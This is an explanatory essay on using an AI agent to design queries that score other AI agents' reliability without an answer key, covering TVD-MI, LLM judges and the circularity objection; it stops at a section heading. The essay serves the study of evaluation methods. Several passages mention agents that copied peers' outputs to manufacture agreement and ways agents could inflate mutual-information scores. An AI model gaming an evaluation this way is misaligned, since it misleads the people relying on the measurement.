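# Using an AI Agent to Design the Questions That Measure Other AI Agents: The Circularity Objection and Its Answers

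## How can one AI agent measure others when there is no answer key?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps: it searches, writes and runs code, reads what comes back and reports a result. Researchers usually measure how well agents work by giving them tasks with known answers and counting the matches. In February 2026 Zachary Robertson, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to measure agents without known answers, in a trial he described in *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs* (2026). He had many agents do the same data analysis. Another agent, the evaluator, then read their work, wrote a set of yes-or-no questions about it, and used the answers to measure how reliable the group was. The obvious objection is that this is circular, because the evaluator reads the data before choosing what to measure. The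 objection concerns the one new step in the method, which otherwise combines fairly old ideas about measurement.

### Work without an answer key

Most tests of language models rely on an answer key. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3 percent used exact matching against a known answer for at least part of the score, and 40.7 percent used no other method. Exact matching suits school mathematics, but not an agent whose job is to compute a figure nobody has computed before.

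Some questions lack an answer key because several answers are defensible. In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers received the same data on football referees and tested the same hypothesis, that referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents in nearly 5,000 runs over three datasets, with the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate fixed in advance. A separate AI auditor threw out about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the remaining analyses still disagreed. For example, some estimated that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their professed ideology, while others estimated the opposite. Anyone who used one of those results as the key would have marked down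 sound work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which set 150 agents to test six hypotheses about one set of stock-market data, also starts from the observation that many empirical questions have no single best specification.

The usual substitute for an answer key is another language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of such LLM judges. In a pairwise comparison, the judge model receives a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences over 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

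That is a good result for preferences, but it is weaker evidence about truth, because the better of two answers can still be wrong and the judge may not notice. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. The reference solution helped the judge most, but open-ended work doesn't have one. GPT-4 is an old model now, but newer judges still miss errors. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents that research a question and write a long report, work with no single correct answer and no standard route to one. They took records of such agents, planted one failure in a copy of each, and checked whether a judge gave the original a strictly higher score. The best judge did so for 45.7 percent of planted reasoning failures,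 54.5 percent of tool-use failures and 47.5 percent of failures in the final report. Ties counted as misses, so these figures do not mean that the judges did worse than chance. Judging step by step raised GPT-5.4's score on reasoning failures from 37.1 to 55.7 percent.

All these judges base their verdicts on fixed material. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes them from newer judges that collect more evidence before deciding. This should help when there is more evidence to find, but it does not create an answer key for a question with several defensible answers.

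### Reliability, validity and correctness

It is easy to slide from "the agents agree" to "the agents are right", and the vocabulary of measurement exists largely to prevent that.

Reliability is the degree to which the same agent, or another like it, would get the same result if it did the task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure one version of this. They run each task several times, take the share of successes $p$, compute $(2p-1)^2$, and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the measure is meant to capture consistency independently of accuracy.

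Validity concerns whether a score measures what it is meant to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest. This matters because nobody can measure "reasoning ability" directly, as they can a person's height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats every test question as an indirect indicator with its own sources of error, such as confusing wording.

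A measurement can be very reliable without being valid at all. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability but would measure only the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges and found two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but strongly favoured answers in one position. For Qwen 3 8B, the favoured position won about 69 percent of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias.

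Correctness, the simplest of these ideas, is whether the answer is true. Suppose twenty agents compute the average waiting time at a hospital, and all of them overlook test entries that the software vendor left in the file. They all report 52 minutes, but the true figure is 41. Their answers are reliable but incorrect. If someone publishes their agreement as a score for "analytical skill", the score also has a validity problem, because this kind of agreement is poor evidence of skill.

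When an agent does the measuring, reliability also has two levels: whether the evaluated agents agree with each other, and whether the evaluator would return the same measurement if run again. Reliability at one level doesn't imply reliability at the other.

### Asking about the source instead of the quality

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) still use a language model as the grader, but they ask it whether two outputs come from the same source instead of which output is better. They call this mutual evaluation. The source is whatever the agents worked on, such as an article to summarise, a paper to review or a sentence to translate.

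If two summaries both mention a bridge that closed on 4 March and a council vote of seven to two, they very probably describe the same article. A reader can tell this without seeing the article or judging which summary is better written. If one summary were vague enough to fit any local news story, the reader could not tell. Shared information here means that one output helps a reader predict the other. In the January 2026 talk *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson (2026) contrasts mutual evaluation with an LLM judge by how they reward agents. When a judge picks the better output, one agent gains what the other loses, whereas in mutual evaluation both agents score higher when both keep what the source contained.

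To turn this into a number one needs two piles of pairs. In a real pair, both outputs come from the same source. In a shuffled pair, they come from different sources. A critic, meaning any rule that sorts pairs into "real" and "shuffled", then goes through both piles. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real pairs that it labels real, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of shuffled pairs that it labels shuffled. Its success is

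$$J = \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1,$$

a statistic that the chemist William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Youden's J is 1 for a critic that never errs and 0 for one that guesses. A critic that lazily labels every pair "real" gets a TPR of 1, a TNR of 0, and so a J of 0.

Peer prediction, an older idea, scores reports against each other instead of against the truth. Suppose a company pays people to review restaurants but cannot check the reviews. If it pays for agreement, all the reviewers can write "good" and collect the money. Peer prediction schemes instead pay each reviewer according to how their report relates statistically to the others, with payments designed to make honest reporting a good strategy. Robertson and Koyejo cite a 2004 paper by Drazen Prelec for the basic idea and build on later work by Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck, who based the payment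 on the information that reports share. Robertson and Koyejo also treat the evaluator as a player in the game, with its own payoff.

### TVD-MI in one table

The quantity behind the critic's J is total variation distance mutual information, or TVD-MI. For two reports $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I_{\mathrm{TVD}}(X;Y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\bigl|P(x,y) - P(x)\,P(y)\bigr|.$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is how often the two reports take the values $x$ and $y$ together, and $P(x)P(y)$ is how often they would if the reports were independent. The formula adds up the absolute differences between these two quantities over all pairs of values, then halves the total.

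Suppose two agents, A and B, read the same few thousand contracts and answer whether each one allows early termination. Both answer yes for 40 percent of the contracts and both answer no for another 40 percent. A answers yes and B no for 10 percent, and A answers no and B yes for the remaining 10 percent. Each agent therefore answers yes half the time. Shuffling pairs A's answer on one contract with B's answer on another, so each of the four combinations then has a frequency of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last two columns of the table are for a variation described below.

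| A | B | Real pairs | Shuffled pairs | Gap | Real pairs after B's flips | Gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.325 | +0.075 |
| yes | no | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.175 | −0.075 |
| no | yes | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.175 | −0.075 |
| no | no | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.325 | +0.075 |
| **TVD-MI** | | | | **0.30** | | **0.15** |

The four gaps add up to 0.60 without their signs, and half of that is 0.30.

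Now try a critic with the rule "if the answers match, label the pair real". Real pairs match 80 percent of the time, so its TPR is 0.8. Shuffled pairs fail to match half the time, so its TNR is 0.5. Hence J = 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.30, the same number. This is no accident. The best possible critic labels a pair "real" exactly when its combination is more common among real pairs than among shuffled ones, and its J is the sum of the positive gaps. Since the gaps cancel overall, the positive ones make up half of the total, which is where the factor one half comes from. (Robertson and Koyejo include the half in their definition and drop it in a later equation. With it, TVD-MI lies between 0 and 1 and matches the critic.)

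A worse critic gets a lower J. One that answers "real" only when both agents said yes has a TPR of 0.40 and a TNR of 0.75, which gives it a J of 0.15. The J of any critic is therefore a lower bound on TVD-MI, up to sampling error, so even an imperfect critic provides useful information.

With yes-or-no answers, TVD-MI cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.30 is higher than it may seem. Two agents that answer yes to everything agree perfectly but score 0, because their answers carry no information about the contract. Two agents that always contradict each other, with yes and no equally common, score the full 0.5 because a reader can infer either agent's answer from the other's. TVD-MI does not measure correctness. If A and B both reversed every answer, so that their right answers became wrong and their wrong answers became right, the table would keep the same entries and TVD-MI would stay at 0.30.

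### Why tampering lowers the score

Suppose B now reverses a random quarter of its answers. The share of pairs in which both say yes falls from 0.40 to 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.325, and the other cells shift in the same way. TVD-MI drops to 0.15. The critic from before gives the same value, because real pairs now match 65 percent of the time and 0.65 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.15.

This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If an agent alters its report using only the report itself and perhaps some private coin tosses, the information shared with another agent's report cannot rise:

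$$I_{\mathrm{TVD}}(\theta(X);Y) \le I_{\mathrm{TVD}}(X;Y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the alteration. The reason is short. Take any critic that does well on the altered reports. A critic with the originals could apply the same alteration itself and then follow the same rule, with the same success. So the best critic for the originals is at least as good.

Robertson and Koyejo base their claim that the score resists gaming on this theorem, but they note its limits. The theorem covers only changes to a finished report, so an agent may still raise its score by going back to the source and adding more detail, useful or not. It also applies only to the true value of TVD-MI, and an estimate from an imperfect critic can move in either direction.

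### The evaluator writes the questions

In the contract example, the question came from outside and the answers were already yes or no. Agents doing open-ended work produce traces, records of what they did and reported, which are much messier. Nobody can tabulate how often two long traces occur together, because no trace occurs twice. Robertson and Koyejo avoided this problem with their same-source critic, whose prompt they wrote themselves.

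In the February trial, Robertson let an agent make that choice. The evaluator read the traces of the agents that had finished the task and wrote 15 yes-or-no queries, such as whether a trace includes a median of about 45 days. It then applied every query to every trace. The answers form a response matrix, a table of zeros and ones, and calculating TVD-MI from it takes only simple arithmetic like that above.

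However, the value of TVD-MI depends on the queries. It is zero if they cover only what every trace has in common, because each row of the matrix is then constant, and it can be large if they cover points on which the traces visibly differ. An evaluator that has read the traces can tell which queries will produce a high value. Robertson raises this difficulty himself, noting that "the evaluator gets to peek at the data and choose what to measure."

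## What happened when an agent designed the test for 36 others?

For the trial, Robertson picked a question he had already answered himself. A week earlier, in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, he had compared the stated timeline of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) with its record. TMLR has no submission deadlines, and speed is one of its selling points. It tells editors to reach a decision within five weeks of the start of the discussion between authors and reviewers, which begins when the third review comes in. Robertson took the dates of 4,865 papers from OpenReview, the website that hosts the journal's reviews, and found a median wait of 45.2 days from third review to decision. The wait exceeded 35 days for 82.5 percent of papers. He said his only analytical choice was to count from the third review.

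He could therefore compare the agents' figures with his own, although the scoring method makes no use of a known answer.

### Fifty attempts, 36 results

*We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs* describes how Robertson then gave the task to 50 agents, 25 running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 on its Claude Opus 4.6. Each received a one-page specification in plain English, with no starter code or examples. The task was to fetch the submissions through OpenReview's API (the interface programs use to request data), compute the time from third review to decision, and report summary statistics. Each agent had ten turns, one script file and its own directory. The run took three hours on a laptop and cost about $20.

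The separate directories matter because agents may otherwise find and copy each other's outputs, and perfect agreement between copies isn't evidence of reliability. Agents without such separation did this in trial runs for *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the study with 150 agents and stock-market data.

Of the 50 agents, 36 finished: 23 of the 25 on Opus 4.5 but only 13 of the 25 on Opus 4.6. The other 14 all ran out of turns while still working out how to get the data. Robertson attributes the gap to Opus 4.5 falling back on simple requests sooner, while Opus 4.6 spent its turns on elaborate ones that didn't work. The evaluation covers only the agents that finished, so the agreement scores below don't reflect the 28 percent chance that someone running a single agent would have got no result.

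### Fifteen queries

The evaluator had its own specification, which set the number and types of queries but not their content. It had to write five queries on core statistics (such as a central value or a sample size), five on methodology (the starting date, which papers to include, how to handle a flaw in the data) and five on presentation (whether the output mentions a compliance rate or an extreme case). The evaluator wrote the queries after reading all 36 traces. One query was whether the agent used the third review as its starting point. With 15 queries and 36 traces, the response matrix had 540 entries.

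Reading the traces first is useful because a list of queries written in advance will miss choices that nobody expected the agents to make. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of how AI analysts arrive at different results, cites an example from Bertran and colleagues, who sorted their agents' analytical choices using a fixed list of categories. About a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit the list, and at least one of those choices changed a conclusion.

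The drawback is that the same 36 traces served both to suggest the queries and to answer them. Researchers often avoid this kind of overlap by setting some data aside, but Robertson reports no such holdout. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), which fits a statistical model to TVD-MI scores from 30 agent configurations, reserved 20 percent of its agent-item pairs before computing any scores. That holdout tested the model rather than a choice of queries, but Robertson could have taken the same precaution here.

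### The fork between first and third review

Of the 36 agents, 31 counted from the third review and got a median of 45.3 days, with 95.7 percent of papers over 28 days, 82.5 percent over 35 and 60.4 percent over 42. Robertson's own audit had the same three percentages. The other five counted from the first review and got a median of about 69 days.

Robertson regards this as a difference of method, not competence, because each group is consistent within itself. But he says the specification called for the time from the third review. If it was as plain as his summary, the five agents failed to follow an instruction rather than choosing a defensible alternative. The specification may have left more room than the summary suggests. Either way, the scoring doesn't distinguish a misreading from a reasonable alternative.

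He also gives the TVD-MI measurement too much credit for identifying a fork that "a human reviewer might miss on first pass." Any credit within the method belongs to the evaluator's reading, because it had read every trace before it wrote a query about the starting point, and the fork was already visible to it. Counting the answers to that query was enough to give the split of 31 to 5. Sorting the 36 medians would have shown the same split without any language model.

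Reading the traces may still be valuable on harder tasks, where the forks are less obvious. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, one fork often accounted for most of the disagreement. The agents' estimates of the change in trading volume had an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of 10.69 percentage points a year. Some agents had measured volume in dollars and others in shares, and this choice explained 95 percent of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the range shrank to between 0.11 and 0.25 points. For two of the six hypotheses, though, the largest fork explained less than a fifth of the variance. In a case like that, a careful reader of the traces might learn more than a list of 36 medians would reveal. The TMLR task is too easy to test this, because once an agent has chosen the starting point, the rest is arithmetic on public dates.

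### What the score compares

Robertson calls the mean pairwise score "welfare", W, and reports a value of 0.140. It is not obvious what the pairs are. His formula computes TVD-MI between query $i$ and query $j$, which would make each pair two queries, compared over the 36 agents. His results, however, are for pairs of agents:

| Pairs of agents | Mean TVD-MI | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both Opus 4.5 | 0.157 | 253 |
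| One of each | 0.134 | 299 |
| Both Opus 4.6 | 0.110 | 78 |

The last column is not in Robertson's post, but it follows from the 23 and 13 agents that finished. None of the calculations from here on are his either. They use the figures he published and not his analysis code, which the post lists as available on GitHub. If W averages over pairs of agents, the three means should combine to give it:

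$$\frac{253 \times 0.157 + 299 \times 0.134 + 78 \times 0.110}{630} = 0.140.$$

They do. W therefore almost certainly compares agents, each represented by its 15 answers. This also fits the underlying theory, where Robertson and Koyejo define the scores for pairs of agents.

For example, suppose two agents both get a yes on 6 of the 15 queries and both get a no on 4. Only the first agent gets a yes on 2 queries, and only the second does on the other 3. The first agent has 8 yeses and the second has 9, so if their answers were unrelated, they would share a yes on $8/15 \times 9/15 = 0.32$ of the queries. They share one on $6/15 = 0.40$, a gap of 0.08. The gap is the same size for each of the four combinations of yes and no, and TVD-MI is half the sum of the four gaps, or 0.16. These two agents differ on a third of the queries and score slightly above the reported average.

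Comparing agents in this way changes what "real" and "shuffled" pairs mean in TVD-MI. A real pair is now two agents' answers to the same query, and a shuffled pair is their answers to two different queries. Robertson describes TVD-MI as a measure of how easily one could tell that two outputs came from the same task. W measures how well one could tell whether two agents were answering the same query. It cannot measure what Robertson describes, because all 36 traces came from one task.

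The score doesn't measure agreement either. Two agents that match on all 15 queries, with 14 yeses and one no, score 0.124, less than the pair above that differed on five. If the evaluator had written eight queries that are true of every trace and seven that are true of none, every pair of agents would score 0.498, the highest value possible with 15 queries. The matrix would then contain no information about how the agents differ.

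This makes the means for the two models hard to interpret. Robertson interprets the higher score within Opus 4.5 as more variation in what those agents report, and the lower score within Opus 4.6 as uniformity. He may be right, since agents that get a yes on nearly everything score low however well they agree. But agents whose answers are mostly unrelated also score low. A mean of 0.110 is compatible with both explanations, and distinguishing them would require the matrix itself.

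### How much of the score is chance?

Fill in two columns of 15 answers by tossing a fair coin for each answer. The columns are unrelated, but their score will almost never be zero, because so few tosses rarely balance out exactly. TVD-MI ignores the sign of the gaps, so these accidents add up and do not cancel. For two columns of $n$ coin tosses, a normal approximation gives an average score of

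$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{4n},$$

which is about 0.100 when $n = 15$. This is a floor of sorts for W, and it makes up most of the reported value.

Robertson's noise test confirms it. He flipped random entries of the response matrix and watched W fall, by 7 percent when he flipped 5 percent of the entries, by 25 percent when he flipped 20 percent, and by 28 percent when he flipped half. Flipping half the entries at random turns the whole matrix into coin tosses, so nothing about the agents survives. W should then land on the floor, and it does:

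| Response matrix | W |
|---|---|
| As the evaluator filled it in | 0.140 |
| 5% of entries flipped | about 0.130 |
| 20% flipped | about 0.105 |
| 50% flipped | about 0.101 |
| Calculated for coin tosses, 15 queries | about 0.100 |
| Agent labels shuffled within each query | 0.130 |

Robertson presents the steady decline as a sign that the measure responds to lost information. That is fair, but the decline stops at 0.10 rather than zero, so a reader who measures 0.140 from zero will greatly overestimate it.

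The last row of the table comes from a permutation test. Robertson shuffled the agent labels within each query, which keeps the number of yeses per query but breaks any link between an agent's answers to different queries. The shuffled matrices had a mean W of 0.130, and 95 percent of them had a W between 0.124 and 0.137. The real W of 0.140 is above that range ($p = 0.0035$).

The shuffled mean is higher than 0.100 because some queries get far more yeses than others. Suppose 34 of the 36 traces report a sample size and only three mention the longest delay. After shuffling, any two agents will still probably both have a yes on the first query and a no on the second, and this counts as shared information. (The figure of 0.130 is also further evidence that W compares agents. If it compared queries over 36 agents, shuffling would make the queries unrelated, and the formula with $n = 36$ gives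 only about 0.066.)

About 0.10 of W is what coin tosses would produce, and another 0.03 comes from some queries being more popular than others. Only the remaining 0.010, or 7 percent of W, depends on which agents gave which answers. That is about the size of the drop from flipping 27 of the 540 entries.

Given these 15 queries, the excess is probably real. The fork is an obvious possible source, since the five agents that started from the first review would differ from the rest on several queries at once. Robertson gives mean scores by model but not by starting point, so the published figures cannot confirm this. They show only that the matrix contains slightly more structure than its shuffled versions, which is a more modest claim than the post's statement that the measurement "detected that the two groups were not informative about each other."

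### Repeat runs and replications

Robertson had three evaluators design queries independently. Their absolute values of W differed, as expected when W depends so much on the choice of queries. He does not report the separate values, so it is unclear whether they differed by more than 0.010. The agents' scores correlated between evaluators at 0.76 to 0.87, and he concludes that the ranking and grouping of the agents are fairly stable. All three evaluators read the same 36 traces, so the correlations show how repeatable the measurement is, not how accurate it is.

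No independent replication of the trial seems to have appeared by October 2026, and a June 2026 copy of Robertson's publication list includes no paper on it. The nearest parallels are *When AI Analysts Disagree* and the work of Bertran and colleagues, which also had many agents work on the same data. Neither had an agent design queries and score the group with TVD-MI. Both give reason for caution about the task, because their agents disagreed widely on questions that left room for judgement, whereas 31 of Robertson's 36 agreed almost exactly. Robertson calls the trial a proof of concept on a simple task, with "one API, one computation, one summary."

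### Robertson's four replies

Robertson answered the charge of circularity in the post before he described the experiment. His four replies are:

1. The evaluator is playing its prescribed role, because in the theory of mutual evaluation an evaluator observes the pattern of responses and applies a decision rule to it.
2. Whether the method generalises is an empirical matter, on which the framework's earlier tests in ten domains and the correlations between evaluators are the evidence so far.
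3. The evaluator must return one fixed function, a set of 15 queries that it applies to every trace alike, so it cannot adjust its assessment from case to case.
4. The evaluator is an estimator and not a judge, since the guarantees come from the scoring rule and the evaluator's skill affects only how useful the estimate is.

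## What exactly is circular about it?

People who call the method circular can mean several different things, and whether those replies work depends on which one they mean. A teacher who reads thirty essays, writes a marking scheme, and then uses it to mark the same essays might face four complaints from a colleague. The first is that the scheme fits accidental features of these essays and would suit the next set less well. The second is that the teacher has decided what a good essay is, and no set of marks could show he decided badly. The third is that, if he taught the class himself, he may share the students' mistakes and so miss them. The fourth is that nobody has assessed the teacher's own work.

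All four complaints carry over to the evaluator:

- Selection: the same traces suggest the queries and then supply the answers.
- Definition: the evaluator decides what reliability consists of, so the score cannot show that it chose wrongly.
- Shared error: the evaluator and the evaluated agents may be the same kind of model, with the same blind spots.
- Regress: the evaluator's own reliability needs measuring, and so does the reliability of whatever measures it.

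Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A human evaluator would remove much of the worry about shared error but could still choose queries that fit chance features of the traces. A fresh batch of traces would deal with those features but leave the definition unchanged.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists call the selection problem circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives a typical case. Researchers record how fast a population of neurons fires before and after a manipulation, and find no overall difference. They notice that some neurons sped up while others slowed down, so they split the population by initial firing rate. This gives them a significant result, with the initially slow neurons speeding up and the initially fast ones slowing down.

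Measurement error alone can produce the same result. Suppose every neuron fires 10 times a second throughout, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. The half with the lower first readings will average about 7.6, and the other half about 12.4. The second readings have fresh errors, so both halves now average about 10. The lower half seems to have gained 2.4 and the upper half to have lost 2.4, although no neuron's firing rate changed.

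*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), is the classic statement of the problem. They checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that used functional MRI in five leading journals in 2008, and found at least one circular analysis in 42 percent of them. They also took scans of people who looked at pictures while doing one of two tasks, and picked out the points in the brain that responded differently between conditions. Then they trained a program on half of the scans and had it guess which kind of picture the person saw and which task they were doing in the other half. The program was right more than 90 percent of the time on both, and did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

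They had used all the scans to choose the points, so splitting the scans into halves did not make the test independent. When they chose the points from separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of picture fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. So one of the two original findings was real but inflated and the other was spurious, and the first analysis did not show which was which.

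Both papers accept selection when the result is statistically independent of the selection rule in the absence of a real effect, as when researchers choose a brain region by anatomy alone. By that standard, Robertson did no harm by fixing the three types of query in advance. This reasoning doesn't cover the content of the queries, because that content came from the traces.

If W only describes these 36 traces, there is no noise to fit, because whether a trace reports a median of 45.3 days is a fact that reading it first doesn't change. But *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs* starts from a broader question, whether independent agents given the same specification would converge, and for that question the 36 traces are a sample. If four agents happened to mention the longest delay, the evaluator could turn that into a query, even though perhaps none or all of the agents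 in the next batch would mention it.

How much this matters depends on the size of the finding. Makin, Tyson-Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, audited their own laboratory's habit of choosing electrodes after seeing the data. They recomputed 249 measurements of one brain response with three fixed sets of electrodes, and the number of significant responses hardly changed (between 169 and 177). Differences in the response between conditions were less robust. Of 40 such effects, 38 were significant with the original electrodes, and 35, 33 and 29 with the fixed sets. In Robertson's trial, the split of 31 agents to 5 is like the basic response, and no plausible choice of queries would make it disappear. The excess of 0.010 in W over the shuffled matrices is small and may not survive a different choice of queries.

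Fresh traces would not fix another problem with that excess. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls an analysis circular if it tests an idea in a way that almost always accepts it, and then accepts the idea because of that test. This can happen by fitting noise, or by testing the idea against a weak alternative that leaves out something already known. Two of Robertson's queries were whether the agent started from the third review and whether it reported a median of about 45 days. On this task, the answer to the first almost determines the answer to the second. Shuffling the answers breaks that link and creates imaginary agents that start from the first review and still get 45 days. If W differs from its value for these agents, the reason may simply be the arithmetic linking the two answers, which nobody doubted.

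### The case for looking first

Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish between which bars appear in a chart of experimental results and how high those bars are. The researchers' assumptions may determine which bars appear, but the data alone should determine their heights. The selection worry is about the heights. The definition worry is that the chart may show the wrong bars even if their heights are right.

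Reliability in the February trial means agreement on whatever the 15 queries cover. A third of them concern presentation, so leaving out an extreme case can count as a departure from the group, just as using a different starting date can. Another evaluator could have asked only about numbers, or mostly about layout, and its W would also have measured "reliability". A reasonably high W doesn't show that the queries were relevant, though a value near zero might be a sign that they were useless.

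A test written blind, the obvious alternative, can miss what matters, as the fixed list of categories in Bertran and colleagues' study did. In *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) warn of the danger in adjusting time windows to recordings of brain activity, but note that researchers have a good reason to do it, because windows set by precedent miss new effects. Qualitative researchers go further and treat looking first as the method. They aren't expected to know the themes before the first interview, so they read some of their interviews, build a codebook (a list of categories with rules for applying them), and then apply it to all the material. Robertson compares the evaluator's job to this kind of work and suggests borrowing its checks, such as whether two coders apply the categories in the same way. That check would show whether the categories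 are clear, but not whether they capture what matters.

People who grade the outputs of language models also seem unable to settle their criteria beforehand. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria for new kinds of bad output and reinterpret old ones. One participant, unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, said "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and compare it to teachers revising a rubric as they grade assignments. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended partly on the outputs.

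This is good evidence that blind tests are incomplete, but it is also an example of what the objectors fear. Two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to accept outputs whose items were mostly proper nouns. They may have realised that the first rule was too strict or relaxed it to suit what the model could do, and we can't tell which from the grades alone.

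The practitioners at least had a purpose to judge revisions against. Two of them had the same criterion, no hashtags, and got the same code to check it, which looked for the hash sign. The code matched the grades of the one who wanted "#Nike" written as "Nike", but not the grades of the one who wanted no entity from a hashtag at all. The right check depends on what the output is for, and an evaluator that has only the traces and a short specification may have little information about that.

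Shankar and colleagues also compared criteria that people had chosen with criteria from a fully automatic system. On 100 product descriptions, four checks built on the human criteria caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, while nine automatic ones caught 49 percent, with the same rate of false alarms. On 84 medical transcripts, both sets caught a third of the bad outputs. The research team supplied both the human criteria and the grades, which weakens the result as support for human judgement. The comparison still shows how one could detect a poor set of queries, by checking it against judgements that did not come from the evaluator.

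### Does a model's verdict add anything to a model's claim?

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that when one language model approves another's claim, we have no more reason to believe the claim than before. If this is right, it makes little difference how the evaluator chose its queries.

"Warrant" here means the chain that links a claim to observations through accepted rules of inference. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, independently validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a weakly supported claim gains high status by passing through a trusted interface, without any such step. For example, an agent consults a "risk expert" tool that is really another language model. The model outputs "high risk", and the software records this guess as an observation, just as it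 would record a reading from a database.

Their main theorem assumes that such software treats agents' statements and tool results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets language models' statements affect a claim's standing. A model's claim can then gain standing from a statement of the same kind, which Romanchuk and Bondar call circular justification. They say a better second model would not help because it too produces statements, not observations. They conclude that using a language model as a judge is structurally unsound unless the system records which statements are observations.

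But a second model's output can support the first's without circularity, even if both are the same kind of statement, if the second model has evidence besides the claim it is checking. In the same way, one witness can support another if he was there and saw something. In Romanchuk and Bondar's example, the validating agent receives only the claim, so it has no other evidence to use. Their own definition, however, allows a verdict to add warrant if it brings in a new observation.

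The evaluator can look at the trace, which is a record of what the agent did. Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into observers (a sensor, a database query), computations (sorting, filtering) and generators (a language model), and they say the first two can supply observations. Searching the trace for "45.3" is a computation. Their premise therefore fails for queries of this sort, because by their definitions the answer is as well supported as a database lookup, even if a language model wrote the question.

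It doesn't fail for everything in the trial, though. Robertson describes each query as targeting a "concrete, deterministically verifiable feature", which code could check, but he doesn't say whether the evaluator applied the queries by running a search or by reading the traces and answering. If it only read them, each entry in the matrix is a model's statement until somebody checks it. A person could at least check fifty of the 540 entries against the traces in an afternoon, which nobody could do for a verdict like "this analysis is sound".

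Some queries also need more than a search. An agent may write that it counted from the third review while its code sorts the reviews by the wrong date. A search would find the agent's statement, but the error can only be found by reading or running the code. Even a correct entry shows only that a trace contains the figure 45.3 days, which may not be how long authors actually wait.

The laundering argument still applies to the choice of queries. The evaluator judged that these 15 features add up to reliability, and no search of the traces can confirm that judgement. A search also can't reveal a query that the evaluator failed to include. Suppose all 36 agents silently dropped a group of papers that they should have counted. An evaluator with the same habits might never think to ask about those papers, and every entry in the matrix would still be true. Robertson names no models other than Claude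 in the post, so the evaluator probably ran on a Claude model too.

### What evidence would answer each worry

Running the same 15 queries on a second batch of traces that the evaluator has not read would test for selection. If they give a similar excess over shuffled answers, the first result was not an accident of the sample. A fairer comparison would also shuffle the answers in a way that preserves the known link between starting point and median.

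Settling the definition requires a standard from outside the score, not more traces of the same kind. For example, the people who will use the analysis could list the differences that would change their decision. Researchers could also plant differences by having some agents exclude a class of papers and others merely reorder their tables, then check whether the evaluator writes queries that detect the exclusion and ignore the reordering.

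Checking for shared errors requires tasks with known answers, especially ones the evaluator's own model tends to get wrong, and different kinds of evaluators, including humans. Robertson's earlier audit gives some outside support for the agents' percentages, but it doesn't test whether the evaluator would have noticed a mistake.

The correlations between Robertson's three evaluators provide some evidence about the regress, but very little about the other worries. To stop the regress, some checks must rely on something other than another model's opinion, such as a text search, a rerun of the code or a person comparing entries with traces.

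## Does the evaluator's prescribed role answer the objection?

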